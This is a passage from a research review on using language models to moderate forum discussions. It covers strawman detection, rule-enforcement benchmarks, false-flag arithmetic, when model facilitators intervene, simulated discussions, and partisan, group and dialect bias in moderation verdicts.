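Newer work has not filled this gap. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) includes straw men, defined as distorting an opponent's argument before refuting it, but it measures whether fallacious arguments mislead language models, not whether models can flag them in someone's comment. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) tested newer OpenAI models, but one of its datasets, taken from election debates, has no straw man among its six categories. When its researchers showed models some wrongly classified examples and asked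 for guidelines on detecting each fallacy, the guidelines mostly described the topics of the texts and contained little about the structure of the argument. Such guidelines would help little with straw men, because a straw man is a mismatch between two texts.

A forum could run a more useful test itself by attaching the same reply to two different comments, one that the reply misrepresents and one that it answers fairly. For example, the reply about planning rules could follow the resident's comment in one version and a comment that did call for abolishing the rules in the other. If a model gives both versions the same verdict, its verdict depends only on the reply's wording.

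A model may not make good use of the earlier comment even when the prompt includes it. D'Alonzo and colleagues got lower scores when they added the original post and previous comments to the prompt, although their human coders had read those too. In *PluRule*, extra context helped only slightly. Both tests cover many kinds of violation that can often be recognized from the comment alone, so context could help much more in detecting strawmen. That benefit still needs to be measured before a forum lets a model accuse people of misrepresentation.

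### Local rules and past decisions

The most demanding test of rule enforcement is *PluRule*, which contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in nine languages. Each test case pairs a comment that broke a named rule with another from the same discussion that apparently did not. For each comment, the model has to name the broken rule or answer that none was broken. A model that always answered "none" would be right half the time. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, was right 58% of the time.

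That score is lower than it would be if the model only had to flag comments, because it gets no credit for noticing a violation but naming the wrong rule. Some comments labeled compliant may also be violations that moderators missed. Even so, a score so close to the trivial baseline suggests that the written rules leave out much of what moderators use to decide. Larger models did little better, as one would expect if the models lack information about the community rather than reasoning ability.

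Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, supplied some of that information. They tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice and a probability instead of text. In one condition, the system received the community's written rules. In another, it also received the five most similar comments that the community's moderators had already judged, with their decisions. Jev generally got better at picking the exact rule a comment had broken when it had the past decisions, even though the list of rules was the same.

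A forum that keeps records of its decisions could easily copy this, but it did not work equally well for both systems. On other datasets, Jev also generally became better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, while Laya often just became more or less likely to report a violation. A forum that tries this should check for both missed violations and false alarms, because a system that flags everything will also identify more of the broken rules.

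A model trained on past moderation decisions also learns the moderators' habits, good and bad. *GASTON* describes a similar failure in r/TumblrInAction, a community that Reddit later banned for hate speech. One model, which represented each community partly by its typical discourse, classified some hateful comments there as acceptable because such comments were typical. In a forum whose members routinely sneer at one group, a model trained on past decisions may treat the sneering as normal.

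*The Gray Area* reports less favourable results from comparing leading language models' verdicts with moderators' final decisions. The test used 1,000 cases from each of 24 subreddits. Half were disputed between moderators and half were undisputed, with equal numbers of removals and approvals in each half. The models did worse on the disputed cases, where they matched the moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals.

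The models may have struggled partly because the reason for moderation often wasn't in the comment itself. Almost 40% of comments in the full logs were there because moderators had put the entire thread under review. When a moderator removes a thread of 200 replies, some fair comments are removed too, and no model could work out why from their wording. The models' failures are therefore better evidence that moderation logs are a poor standard for testing models than that models can't recognise a bad comment. Forums that train or test a model on old logs without cleaning them first may run into the same problem.

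### What communities value

A charity norm also requires positive conduct. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise comments that a community values. Their benchmark contains 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including three about politics. They counted a comment as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the top 5% for its community, and as not valued if it was below the 70th percentile. They left out the comments in between, which makes the task easier than it would be in a real forum.

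They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen one from the other group. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Approach | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity score, with less toxic comments ranked higher | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted, comment only | 0.53 to 0.57 |
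| GPT-4o, prompted, with the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained on the task, comment only | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, an encoder trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

An encoder is a small language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier instead of generating text. Here it beat much larger models that had received only instructions. Similarly, in fallacy detection, a small encoder trained on labelled examples outscored GPT-4 with a plain prompt by a wide margin on four of Jeong and colleagues' five datasets. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues also found that small trained models could identify which of a community's rules a comment had broken, and that they still outperformed earlier systems in communities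 absent from their training data. A forum with thousands of past decisions should at least try a trained classifier before it pays for a large model.

The comparison in VASTU is somewhat unfair to the prompted models. Their prompt asked whether a comment was in the community's top 5%, but half the test comments were. A model that followed the prompt literally would answer yes far too rarely, which probably explains part of why plainly prompted models missed more than 80% of the valued comments. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, which puts them at a disadvantage on AUROC because probabilities allow a finer ranking. Without these disadvantages, the trained models would probably still have scored higher, but by less.

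VASTU also predicts popularity, not compliance with rules. The votes date from May 2016 to February 2017, a period that includes the 2016 US presidential election. Goyal and colleagues found that the models missed inside references and casual humour, which the communities liked. In a political forum, some of that humour is mockery of the other side, so a model that became better at predicting upvotes could become worse at enforcing charity. The results do show that low toxicity was slightly worse than guessing as a way to find comments that people valued, and that the models did better when they were given the comment being answered.

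### Old models, newer models and ambiguous cases

Some early results are now mainly of historical interest. *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the rules of r/AskHistorians, a strictly moderated history forum. Precision or recall was below 70% for half the rules, even though the test excluded borderline cases. The GPT-3.5 results in *LLM-Mod* date from the same period, and the GPT-4 fallacy scores are also out of date. GPT-4.1, which produced the arrogance scores, is several generations behind the models that forums can use in December 2026.

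Newer models have probably improved most at comparing two texts that are both in the prompt, such as a strawman and the argument it misrepresents. The evidence that they have improved at applying local norms is weaker. GPT-5.2 did little better than a trivial answer on PluRule, and GPT-5-mini did worse on VASTU than the older GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini is a small model that rarely answered yes, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

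Ambiguity in the labels also limits how high scores can rise, and a November 2026 test gives a rough idea of how much. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* (Rashid, 2026) tested whether models could classify Reddit posts about weight in pregnancy as positive, negative or neutral. Sentiment is not a discussion norm, but the posts are emotional and often indirect, and two experts agreed on only 59% of them before discussing their differences. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best among the untrained models in the main comparison, with a weighted F1 of 0.66. It made 52 errors on 150 posts, 29 of them on posts where the experts had initially disagreed.

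If the experts disagreed about the test posts as often as about the full set, the model was wrong on roughly 47% of the disputed posts and 26% of the others. Many of the errors on disputed posts are arguably differences of opinion, but the errors on the other posts look like real mistakes that a better model could avoid. Disagreement between the experts therefore explains a good part of the error rate, but not all of it.

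Comments were harder than posts. Rashid ran Gemini 3 Flash and an OpenAI model on unlabelled posts and comments. The two models agreed on 92% of the posts but only 46% of the comments, where agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.10). This may be because short replies depend heavily on what they answer. The result should worry forums, since moderators of a heated thread deal mostly with short replies.

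### False flags in quiet and heated threads

Precision falls when violations are rare, as the example from *LLM-Mod* showed. If the share of uncharitable comments is b, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments, of which 500 are uncharitable, and its model has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The model correctly flags 300 of the 500 uncharitable comments. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 acceptable comments, which is 475. Precision is 300 out of 775, or about 39%, so most of the comments it flags are acceptable.

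In a heated thread where 30% of comments are uncharitable, the same model's precision rises to about 84%. Out of 10,000 comments, it correctly flags 1,800 of the 3,000 uncharitable ones and wrongly flags 350 of the 7,000 others.

The 5% is an assumption, but the calculation can be repeated with measured error rates from published results. The false-positive rates below are calculated from each test's other figures. Amazon's Nova Lite and Mistral Large are two of the twelve models in the test of personal attacks.

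| Model and task | F1 in its own test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 5% of comments break the rule | Precision if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model | – | 60% | 5% | 39% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1, arrogance | 0.56 | 58% | about 9% | 25% | 73% |
| Nova Lite, personal attacks | 0.73 | 61% | about 4% | 46% | 87% |
| Mistral Large, personal attacks | 0.88 | 96% | about 19% | 21% | 69% |

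Mistral Large has by far the best F1 and the worst precision in both columns. It catches almost every attack, but it also flags nearly one in five acceptable comments. This is easy to miss in the test results because almost half of the test comments were attacks. The model with the highest F1 could easily be the wrong choice, depending on what the forum does with flagged comments. Mistral Large would suit a forum where moderators read every flagged comment and have time to do so, because it misses so few attacks. Nova Lite would be much safer if the forum hid flagged comments automatically.

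The false-positive rate in the quiet forum would have to fall to about 0.35% for nine in ten flags to be correct with recall still at 60%. None of the four models in the table comes close to that rate. A forum can raise its threshold for flagging, or it can limit automatic action to flagrant cases and use only advice or human review for the rest.

The figures for the heated thread are probably too optimistic. They assume that the model wrongly flags acceptable comments at the same rate there as elsewhere, but more of the acceptable comments in a heated thread are angry, sarcastic or full of quoted insults, like the reply about the 4,000 extra students. If the false-positive rate doubled to 10%, precision would drop from 84% to 72%. People also disagree more about such comments, so the counts of right and wrong flags are less certain. A forum needs to measure the false-positive rate in its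 own heated threads, not just on a random sample of its ordinary comments.

High precision doesn't protect careful members from wrong flags. At a false-positive rate of 5%, somebody who posts 20 acceptable comments has about a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that misclassifies one person's dry humour will tend to do so again. Some members would therefore get several wrong flags while others got none.

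## When models step into a discussion

Some correct flags aren't worth acting on. If the resident in the housing thread has already replied "I only meant flats near the station", a moderator's note about the strawman adds nothing and may restart the quarrel. A facilitator has to decide after every comment whether to speak, and tests of classification accuracy don't measure that decision.

People agree even less on when a moderator should step in than on what counts as condescension. Vecchi and colleagues asked five people with professional or research experience of moderation whether each of 225 comments needed a moderator. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.055 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. They were generally reluctant to act and marked fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers marked up to 90%. With so little agreement, researchers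 have no set of correct answers for judging a model's timing. They can still compare how often models and people step in, and look for cases where a model steps in and no person would.

### Ten people and six models

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) made that comparison in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*. They cut forum threads, debates and radio discussions into excerpts of six comments, of which 721 were usable. Their ten participants were experts in computational social science, not working moderators, and had practised by classifying 830 comments from facilitated discussions. For each excerpt, the participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would step in to encourage a behaviour, whether they would step in to discourage one, and whether the discussion needed no intervention. Six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families answered the same questions.

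Most of the ten human participants chose not to intervene in most excerpts. Seven were very cautious, and the other three were somewhat readier to offer encouragement. The models intervened far more and relied more heavily on encouragement. In 36 excerpts, the models' majority verdict was one that no human participant had chosen. In the five most extreme cases, which the researchers examined closely, people were telling stories and exchanging views without quarrelling. In one, the speakers were discussing gender and the job market, with anecdotes about their own workplaces. The researchers hypothesise that the models may have treated the calm as something to praise. The equivalent in the town forum would be a note thanking two neighbours for their respectful exchange about bus times. One such note would be harmless, but frequent ones would irritate people.

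The participants' differences seem to reflect settled preferences. When the team secretly repeated some excerpts, eight of the ten participants gave the same answer every time. Some disagreements arose because people focused on different comments. In an argument about political correctness and the First World War, for example, half the participants wanted to encourage the polite, hedged opening, while the other half wanted to discourage the sharper tone that followed.

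Part of the gap between people and models may come from the instructions. The guidelines for the human participants warned that too many interventions can provoke a bad reaction, because "no one wants to be constantly told what to say", but the models' prompt didn't include that warning. The scoring may matter too. A rating of 3 or more for encouragement counted as an intervention even if the same judge gave "no intervention needed" a 5. Both people and models gave many middling ratings for encouragement, so the intervention totals depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

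Tsirmpas and colleagues didn't test any leading proprietary models because they wanted results that others could reproduce at low cost and didn't want to risk leaking an unlicensed dataset to a company's model. They concede that proprietary models may do better, so the survey is weak evidence about the strongest systems available in December 2026. The excerpts also lacked the thread's history. Six comments can't show whether a member has already ignored two warnings, which is what the Reddit moderators in Heitmayer's interviews most wanted to know.

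### Predicting when a facilitator spoke

The same team also tested models against what real facilitators had done. Given a comment and the three before it, a model had to predict whether a facilitator spoke next. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small encoder, on part of the data, but only prompted the six language models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, facilitator speaks | F1, facilitator stays silent |
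|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.400 | 0.555 | 0.478 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.316 | 0.986 | 0.476 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.313 | 0.677 | 0.425 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.253 | 0.197 | 0.194 | 0.659 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.285 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.716 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.236 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.728 |

ModernBERT has the best F1 score for predicting an intervention, 0.478, but OLMo 3 7B came within 0.002 of it by predicting an intervention almost every time. If facilitators speak next in a share p of cases, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). Here p was roughly 0.32, which gives 0.48. ModernBERT did learn something, since 40% of its predicted interventions were right and it was much better at recognising when facilitators kept quiet. But if a forum followed its predictions, three in five of the forum's interventions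 would still come at the wrong moment. Raising the threshold for intervening wouldn't fix this, because when the researchers raised it, precision hardly changed and recall fell quickly.

Llama 3.3 70B and the two 32B models made the opposite mistake and missed at least 80% of the moments when a facilitator spoke. Yet the six models as a group had intervened too often in the survey. The excerpts were different, but so were the prompts. The survey prompt asked for three ratings and listed many kinds of conduct that deserve encouragement, while this one asked for a 0 or a 1. Over-intervention therefore looks more like something the prompt can switch on or off than a fixed trait of a model. A forum should count interventions again whenever it changes the prompt, even if the rules in it stay the same.

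Some of the failure also comes from the data. Facilitators make comments that aren't needed at that moment, such as "Thank you, Joe". The Wikipedia discussions in the test had no designated facilitators, so the researchers counted comments as facilitation if they did things like ask a question or suggest a compromise. Results varied widely even when a model could read the comment and only had to say whether a facilitator wrote it. Qwen 2.5 32B reached an F1 of 0.904 on public consultations about proposed US regulations, where trained moderators have a recognisable style, but 0.301 on the Wikipedia disputes. If models can't recognise facilitation in a comment they can read, timing alone probably doesn't explain their low scores for predicting it.

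### Discussions with simulated users

Old threads can't show what an intervention would have changed, so researchers test interventions cheaply by having language models play the users as well as the facilitator. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) presents a tool for this called SynDisco. Each discussion opens with comments from a real r/ChangeMyView argument. A model then plays several users, with ages, jobs and backgrounds taken from profiles based on US census data, and each user has a 30% chance of being a troll. The same model also plays the facilitator, who can reply or stay silent after every comment.

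The team compared four conditions: no facilitator, a brief instruction to keep things civil, guidelines written for human moderators of the public consultations, and a hands-off approach in which the facilitator may explain but not give opinions or directions. They ran 30 discussions per condition on each of six open-weight models, 720 in all.

The facilitators spoke at nearly every opportunity, although their prompts told them to act only when necessary. Only Qwen 2.5 32B held back somewhat, probably because its simulated users were seldom toxic. This supports the survey on an important point, because here the models had been asked for restraint. But a model had to return an empty reply to stay silent, and developers train chatbots to answer. Simulated users, who could also stay silent, spoke 97% of the time. The frequent interventions may therefore have little to do with how well the models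 judge when to facilitate. A forum could first ask the model whether to intervene, and request a message only if the answer is yes. That would probably reduce the number of interventions, but given the timing scores, the remaining ones probably still wouldn't be well timed.

Facilitation made the discussions slightly less toxic. On Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, users averaged 0.184 without a facilitator, and the three kinds of facilitator lowered this by 0.030 to 0.040. The hands-off approach reduced toxicity most and the one-line instruction least, but the 0.010 difference between them is smaller than the standard error of the hands-off estimate. These results offer little evidence that carefully written guidelines reduce overall toxicity more than a one-line instruction does.

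The choice of strategy also made no significant difference to the next comment by the user the facilitator had just answered. Whether that user was a troll and how toxic the previous comment was mattered much more. Tsirmpas and colleagues conclude that strategies affect the whole discussion rather than the person corrected. They may be right, but this part of the analysis compared facilitators only with one another, so it can't show whether being corrected had any effect.

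*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) runs each conversation twice, which no real forum can do. Its simulator, COSMOS, has 30 users with demographic details and personality scores. One version runs without moderation. In the other, a user whose post is too toxic receives a moderator's message, which the software adds to that user's prompt from then on. Everything else starts out the same, so the differences between the two versions come from the moderation.

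Across five runs, the effect of a standard message on total toxicity ranged from a 6% fall to a 5% rise. Messages that a model wrote for each user, in whatever tone it chose, cut toxicity by 8% to 11% in four runs and had no effect in the fifth. Three of those four reductions are significant only by a lenient test. When the researchers required the personalised messages to be kind, or to be stern, the results were less consistent, and toxicity rose by 6% in one run. Fidone and colleagues describe personalised moderation as superior, which is fair for the averages but generous given how much the runs varied. The model was also given each user's personality scores and politics, which most forums don't have and most members wouldn't want them to collect.

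Bans had much larger effects. Banning users after their second toxic post roughly halved total toxicity but removed 45% of all posts and comments. More than half of the removed content was below the toxicity threshold. The simulation probably exaggerates this loss because it also removes replies to a banned user's missing posts, whereas real people would have replied to something else. With a tolerance of eight toxic posts, only 4% of content was lost, and toxicity fell by about the same percentage.

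Both simulators measure toxicity, so a courteous strawman would count as a success in either.

### The wording of an intervention

Some studies examine what a model should say when it intervenes, leaving aside the timing. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4, but the users it moderated were human. Crowdworkers played the part of Reddit users who had posted controversial comments. They exchanged three messages with a model acting as moderator, then rated the model from 0 to 4.

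The best prompt had GPT-4 ask Socratic questions, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy that gets people to examine their own beliefs. The crowdworkers who role-played the discussions rated it 3.24 for specificity and 3.30 for fairness, but only 2.62 for making them more cooperative and 2.46 for making them more respectful. Other people who read the finished conversations rated those last two effects lower, at 1.89 and 1.78. Either the role-players felt a change that didn't show in their writing, or they were being polite about the moderator. Role-players who liked their character also reported more change, which is a reason for caution about role-play, since real forum members defend their own opinions.

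Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, tested newer models on flame wars, which are long exchanges of personal attacks. They collected 737 hostile Reddit threads on subjects from football to religion. Twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had to assess who was being unfair and where the argument escalated, and to write a message to calm it. Another model scored the results against principles drawn up for each thread.

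All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41 out of 10. Li and colleagues say that the proprietary models clearly beat the open ones, but the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 8.23 and GPT-5 scored 8.21. The judge, Llama 3 8B, was also a small model. When Cho and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings broadly followed people's but didn't reliably separate moderators of similar quality. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 helped write the principles, so the principles may have favoured their style. These scores are better evidence that all the models can write a plausible mediating message than that any one model is best.

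The researchers had a small model write the users' replies to messages from six small open models, to see what might happen next. They report that the replies became less toxic and used fewer exclamation marks, while argumentativeness barely changed. That could be good news for a forum with charity norms, since people who disagree without insulting each other are following the rules. The study didn't measure whether the users had started to describe each other's views correctly, which would matter more.

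The models' messages were also much longer and harder to read than those of human mediators, who asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. Some of the difference may come from the source material, since the human messages came from an older collection and concerned different threads. Still, length is a drawback in a heated thread. A short question like "Did you mean all planning rules, or just the ones near the station?" gives the person who wrote the strawman something to answer, which three balanced paragraphs on the value of dialogue probably don't.

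### Cheap failures and staged hostility

A forum can use simulated discussions to find and discard bad prompts before any member sees them. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimate that their 1,800 simulated discussions, including those used to test the design, cost about $59 to run, and that the same number with human participants would have cost $16,758. If a prompt makes a facilitator answer every comment, lecture users or scold the wrong person in a simulated thread, it will probably do so in a real one, because the fault is in the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on how people respond.

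These simulations don't show how real people take being corrected, because the hostility in them depends on how researchers prompt the models. In SynDisco, telling some users to be trolls made those users toxic, but the others ignored them. Hostility spread only when the researchers also told ordinary users to respond to provocation, and then toxicity rose even in discussions without trolls. For four of the six models, the added instruction also made the variety of wording less like that of human discussions. Fidone and colleagues used a model without the usual safety restrictions and still had to choose between prompts. They kept the one that told users to adjust their toxicity to their profile and the situation, because its output came closest to the toxicity of real Reddit comments.

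The instructions given to the models therefore largely determine how angry such a discussion gets, and they may also determine how the simulated users respond to a moderator. A model that acts offended only when instructed to is a poor guide to whether a tenant, told in public that their reply was uncharitable, will rewrite it, argue with the moderator or leave the forum. Neither team compared its simulated users' reactions to moderation with those of real people. A strategy that fails in simulation may be worth dropping, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested with people who are arguing on their own behalf.

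## Whether the same conduct gets the same verdict

A moderator model can do well on average and still flag one side's jibes while letting the other side's through. In the housing thread, supporters and opponents of flats will both notice whose comments the model flags, and they will soon stop trusting even a fairly accurate model if it looks partisan.

A matched-pair test checks for this directly. The tester writes two comments containing the same insult or distortion, changes only the political side, the target group or the writer's dialect, and compares the model's verdicts. These invented pairs cover the three violations:

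| Norm | One version | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| Against mockery | To a Labour councillor who has posted a budget: "Did you work this out on a beer mat?" | The same question to a Conservative councillor who has posted the same budget |
| Against strawmanning | Comment: "Allow four-storey flats near the station." Reply: "So you'd scrap planning rules altogether." | Comment: "Keep the two-storey limit near the station." Reply: "So you'd ban building altogether." |
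| Against vilification | "Labour voters are a cancer on this town." | "Conservative voters are a cancer on this town." |

The vilification pair is the easiest to write because only one word changes. In the mockery pair the jibe is identical, so the test works only if the prompt includes the councillor's party. The strawman pair requires four texts, and someone has to judge whether the two exaggerations are equally large. A person who wants flats may think "ban building altogether" is close to what the other side believes. It makes sense to show the pairs to people from both sides before the test and discard any that either side rejects.

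*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a fair swap. Both versions must carry the same meaning, and the swapped word must not interact with the rest of the sentence. Political insults often fail the second condition. "You'd have us all back in the 1950s" is a stock jibe at conservatives but would puzzle people if aimed at a socialist. Dialect pairs are simpler because they keep the meaning and change the grammar or vocabulary, as in "You haven't read anything I wrote" and "You ain't read nothing I wrote".

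The direction of the differences matters as much as their number. Suppose a forum tests the model on 200 pairs and it gives different verdicts on 24 of them. If 12 go against each side, the model is inconsistent but not partisan. If 18 go against one side and 6 against the other, a lean is the more likely explanation, because an inconsistent model with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The forum should also submit identical comments twice to see how often the verdict changes for no reason.

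Most of the main audits concern hate speech or toxicity, so they provide useful evidence about vilification, weaker evidence about mockery, and hardly any about strawmanning.

### Changing the party

An early test changed only the party name attached to a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, whether each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos was positive, negative or neutral on the subject. Each model saw every statement once without a party and once under the name of each of four parties.

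Attributing a statement to the far-right Freedom Party made the models 17 percentage points more likely to call it negative, and attributing it to the Greens made them 14 points more likely to call it positive. The two centrist parties' names had smaller effects. When ten human coders judged the same statements in an earlier experiment, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected their judgments.

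This test measured political stance, and a party's name is arguably fair evidence of what a vague statement about immigration means. A moderator has no such justification for considering party, because the beer-mat question is equally mocking whichever councillor it targets. But mockery is often vague too, and these models relied on the party's name when the text offered little other evidence.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) comes closer to moderation. It measured how much the false-positive rate rose when a comment began with a prefix about a political topic.

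| Model | Rise with a Democratic prefix | Rise with a Republican prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 points | 0.16 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.38 points | 1.16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.18 points | 1.06 points |

On 10,000 acceptable comments, GPT-3.5 would wrongly flag about 116 more with the Republican prefix and 38 more with the Democratic one. GPT-4's difference is small enough to be chance. All of these effects are small compared with GPT-4.1's 9% false-positive rate on arrogance. The prefix marks what a comment is about, not who wrote it, and Democrats often write about Republicans, so the extra false flags could fall on people defending the Republican party or on people criticising it.

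### Politics in the prompt

Much larger asymmetries appear when the prompt gives the model a political identity. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, asked models to answer a 62-question political quiz while playing thousands of fictional people. They kept the personas whose answers landed at the far left or far right, then had the models judge 688 abusive Reddit comments aimed at political groups. Every comment in the set carried a hateful label, so the share that a model flagged is its recall. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

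| Target of the abuse | Flagged with a left-wing persona | Flagged with a right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |

With either persona, the model was better at catching attacks on that persona's own side. Qwen2.5 32B showed the same pattern more weakly. The small Llama 3.1 8B flagged more content with a left-wing persona, regardless of the target.

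An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed any of this. On a general hate speech test, Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. The personas mainly shifted the model's verdicts on borderline cases, in opposite directions.

Averaging the two columns gives 57% for Democrats, 62% for Republicans, 60% for liberals and 58% for conservatives, with no clear tilt either way. But each group's abusers wrote different comments, so these averages don't compare matched pairs. They also don't show what the model would do without a persona.

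A forum might well begin its moderator model's prompt with "You moderate a community for progressive activists". That could have some of the same effect as telling the model to be a partisan, which no sensible forum would do. The effect would probably be smaller, because the personas here were extreme by design.

A model given a political persona doesn't always favour that persona's side. In *SubData* (2024), left-wing personas raised detection of hate speech against every target group, including Christians, men and white people, which looks more like a stricter threshold than favouritism. The choice of model mattered more than the persona. Averaged over left-wing and right-wing personas, Llama flagged 49% of the hateful statements, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%.

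Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that political personas swayed "uncensored" models more easily than standard ones. Uncensored models have had most of their safety training removed or never received it, and some forum owners may be tempted to use them because they expect them to be more neutral. The uncensored models were also less accurate at detecting hate speech (64.1% against 69.0%).

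### Changing the target group

The largest matched test swapped target groups. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 groups with a fixed stock of hostile phrases, and added some positive and neutral phrases as controls. That made about 1.34 million sentences, which they ran through seven systems. The systems included general chatbot models, Perspective, and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. Each returned a score from 0 to 1 for hate speech. Here are the average scores of six of them for identical hostile sentences about two groups:

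| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

Fasching and Lelkes emphasise the striking differences between systems. Some of these differences are a matter of scale, because one system's 0.6 may mean the same as another's 0.8. Scale is less able to explain the differences within one system's scores, since the phrases are the same and only the target changes.

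For hate speech, a lower score for abuse of "woke people" may be right, because Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics, which include religion but not being woke. Across all seven systems, hostile sentences averaged 0.79 when they targeted a race and 0.56 when they targeted an ideological group.

Charity norms have no list of protected groups. A rule against vilification protects woke people, Christians and the opposition's housing spokesman equally. A forum that enforces it with a ready-made hate speech filter will therefore give the weakest protection to political opponents, the people the rule is mostly meant to protect. A written rule that covers political groups might close much of the gap. This audit didn't test that, because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the chatbot models no definition of hate speech.

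Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to control sentences that were positive about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 or 0.03. Mistral's service was apparently reacting to the group's name. If so, someone who followed The Motte's rule on representing other people's views by carefully summarizing what the alt-right believes could be flagged for hatred.

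These findings don't establish which system is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are extending the work by comparing the systems' verdicts with human perceptions. Their test sentences came from templates, so they lack the hints and in-jokes of a real thread, and the chatbot models they tested date from 2024.

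### Commercial services and dialect

Hartmann and colleagues found a similar reliance on group names in 2024, when they used about five million queries to audit how five commercial moderation services detect hate speech. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtle and partly machine-written hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Google's text moderation service missed 36% and wrongly flagged 39%. It flagged 385 of the 400 comments about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

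The same service's error rate could also vary widely between collections of comments. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable comments in ToxiGen but 41% in HateXplain, a collection of short and often crude posts. The other four services wrongly flagged an even higher share in HateXplain. Some of these flags were counted as wrong only because the posts were mislabeled. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the wrong flags from both collections and judged that 2% to 13% of the posts, depending on the service, were hateful after all.

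Error rates by group can't prove bias on their own, since people say different things about different groups. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also tested matched pairs, replacing a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, while terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly. The researchers expected a large effect for Muslims, because Google's service had made so many errors on comments about them, but the pairs didn't show one. They suspect other words in those comments, such as "Islam", caused the errors.

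Between 6% and 9% of the wrong flags examined were on counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hatred. A model enforcing a charity rule could likewise wrongly flag people who quote the cancer remark to condemn it.

Dialect has had less attention. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether hate speech verdicts change when a comment carries signs of the speaker's linguistic identity. In the 2024 preprint, they tested four models and added those signs in two ways, by stating the speaker's ethnicity outright or by implying it through features such as dialect. Verdicts flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and larger models were more robust.

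Dialect bias could well be a greater danger for charity rules than for hate speech rules, because mockery depends heavily on tone. A model trained mostly on standard English may label a comment rude because of grammar that is ordinary to the person who wrote it. Audits of hate speech detection can't settle whether this happens with charity rules, but a forum could test it with little effort by rewriting a few dozen of its own acceptable comments in its members' dialects and checking whether the model flags them.

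### Why flag rates mislead

Matched pairs use artificial comments, so a forum's moderators will also want to know how the model treats what members really write. Comparing how often it flags each side is misleading if the sides break the rules at different rates.

Suppose two sides post 1,000 comments each, with 100 violations from side A and 50 from side B. On each side, the model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable comments.

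| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 36 of 900 | 38 of 950 |
| All flags | 116 | 78 |
| Precision | 69% | 51% |

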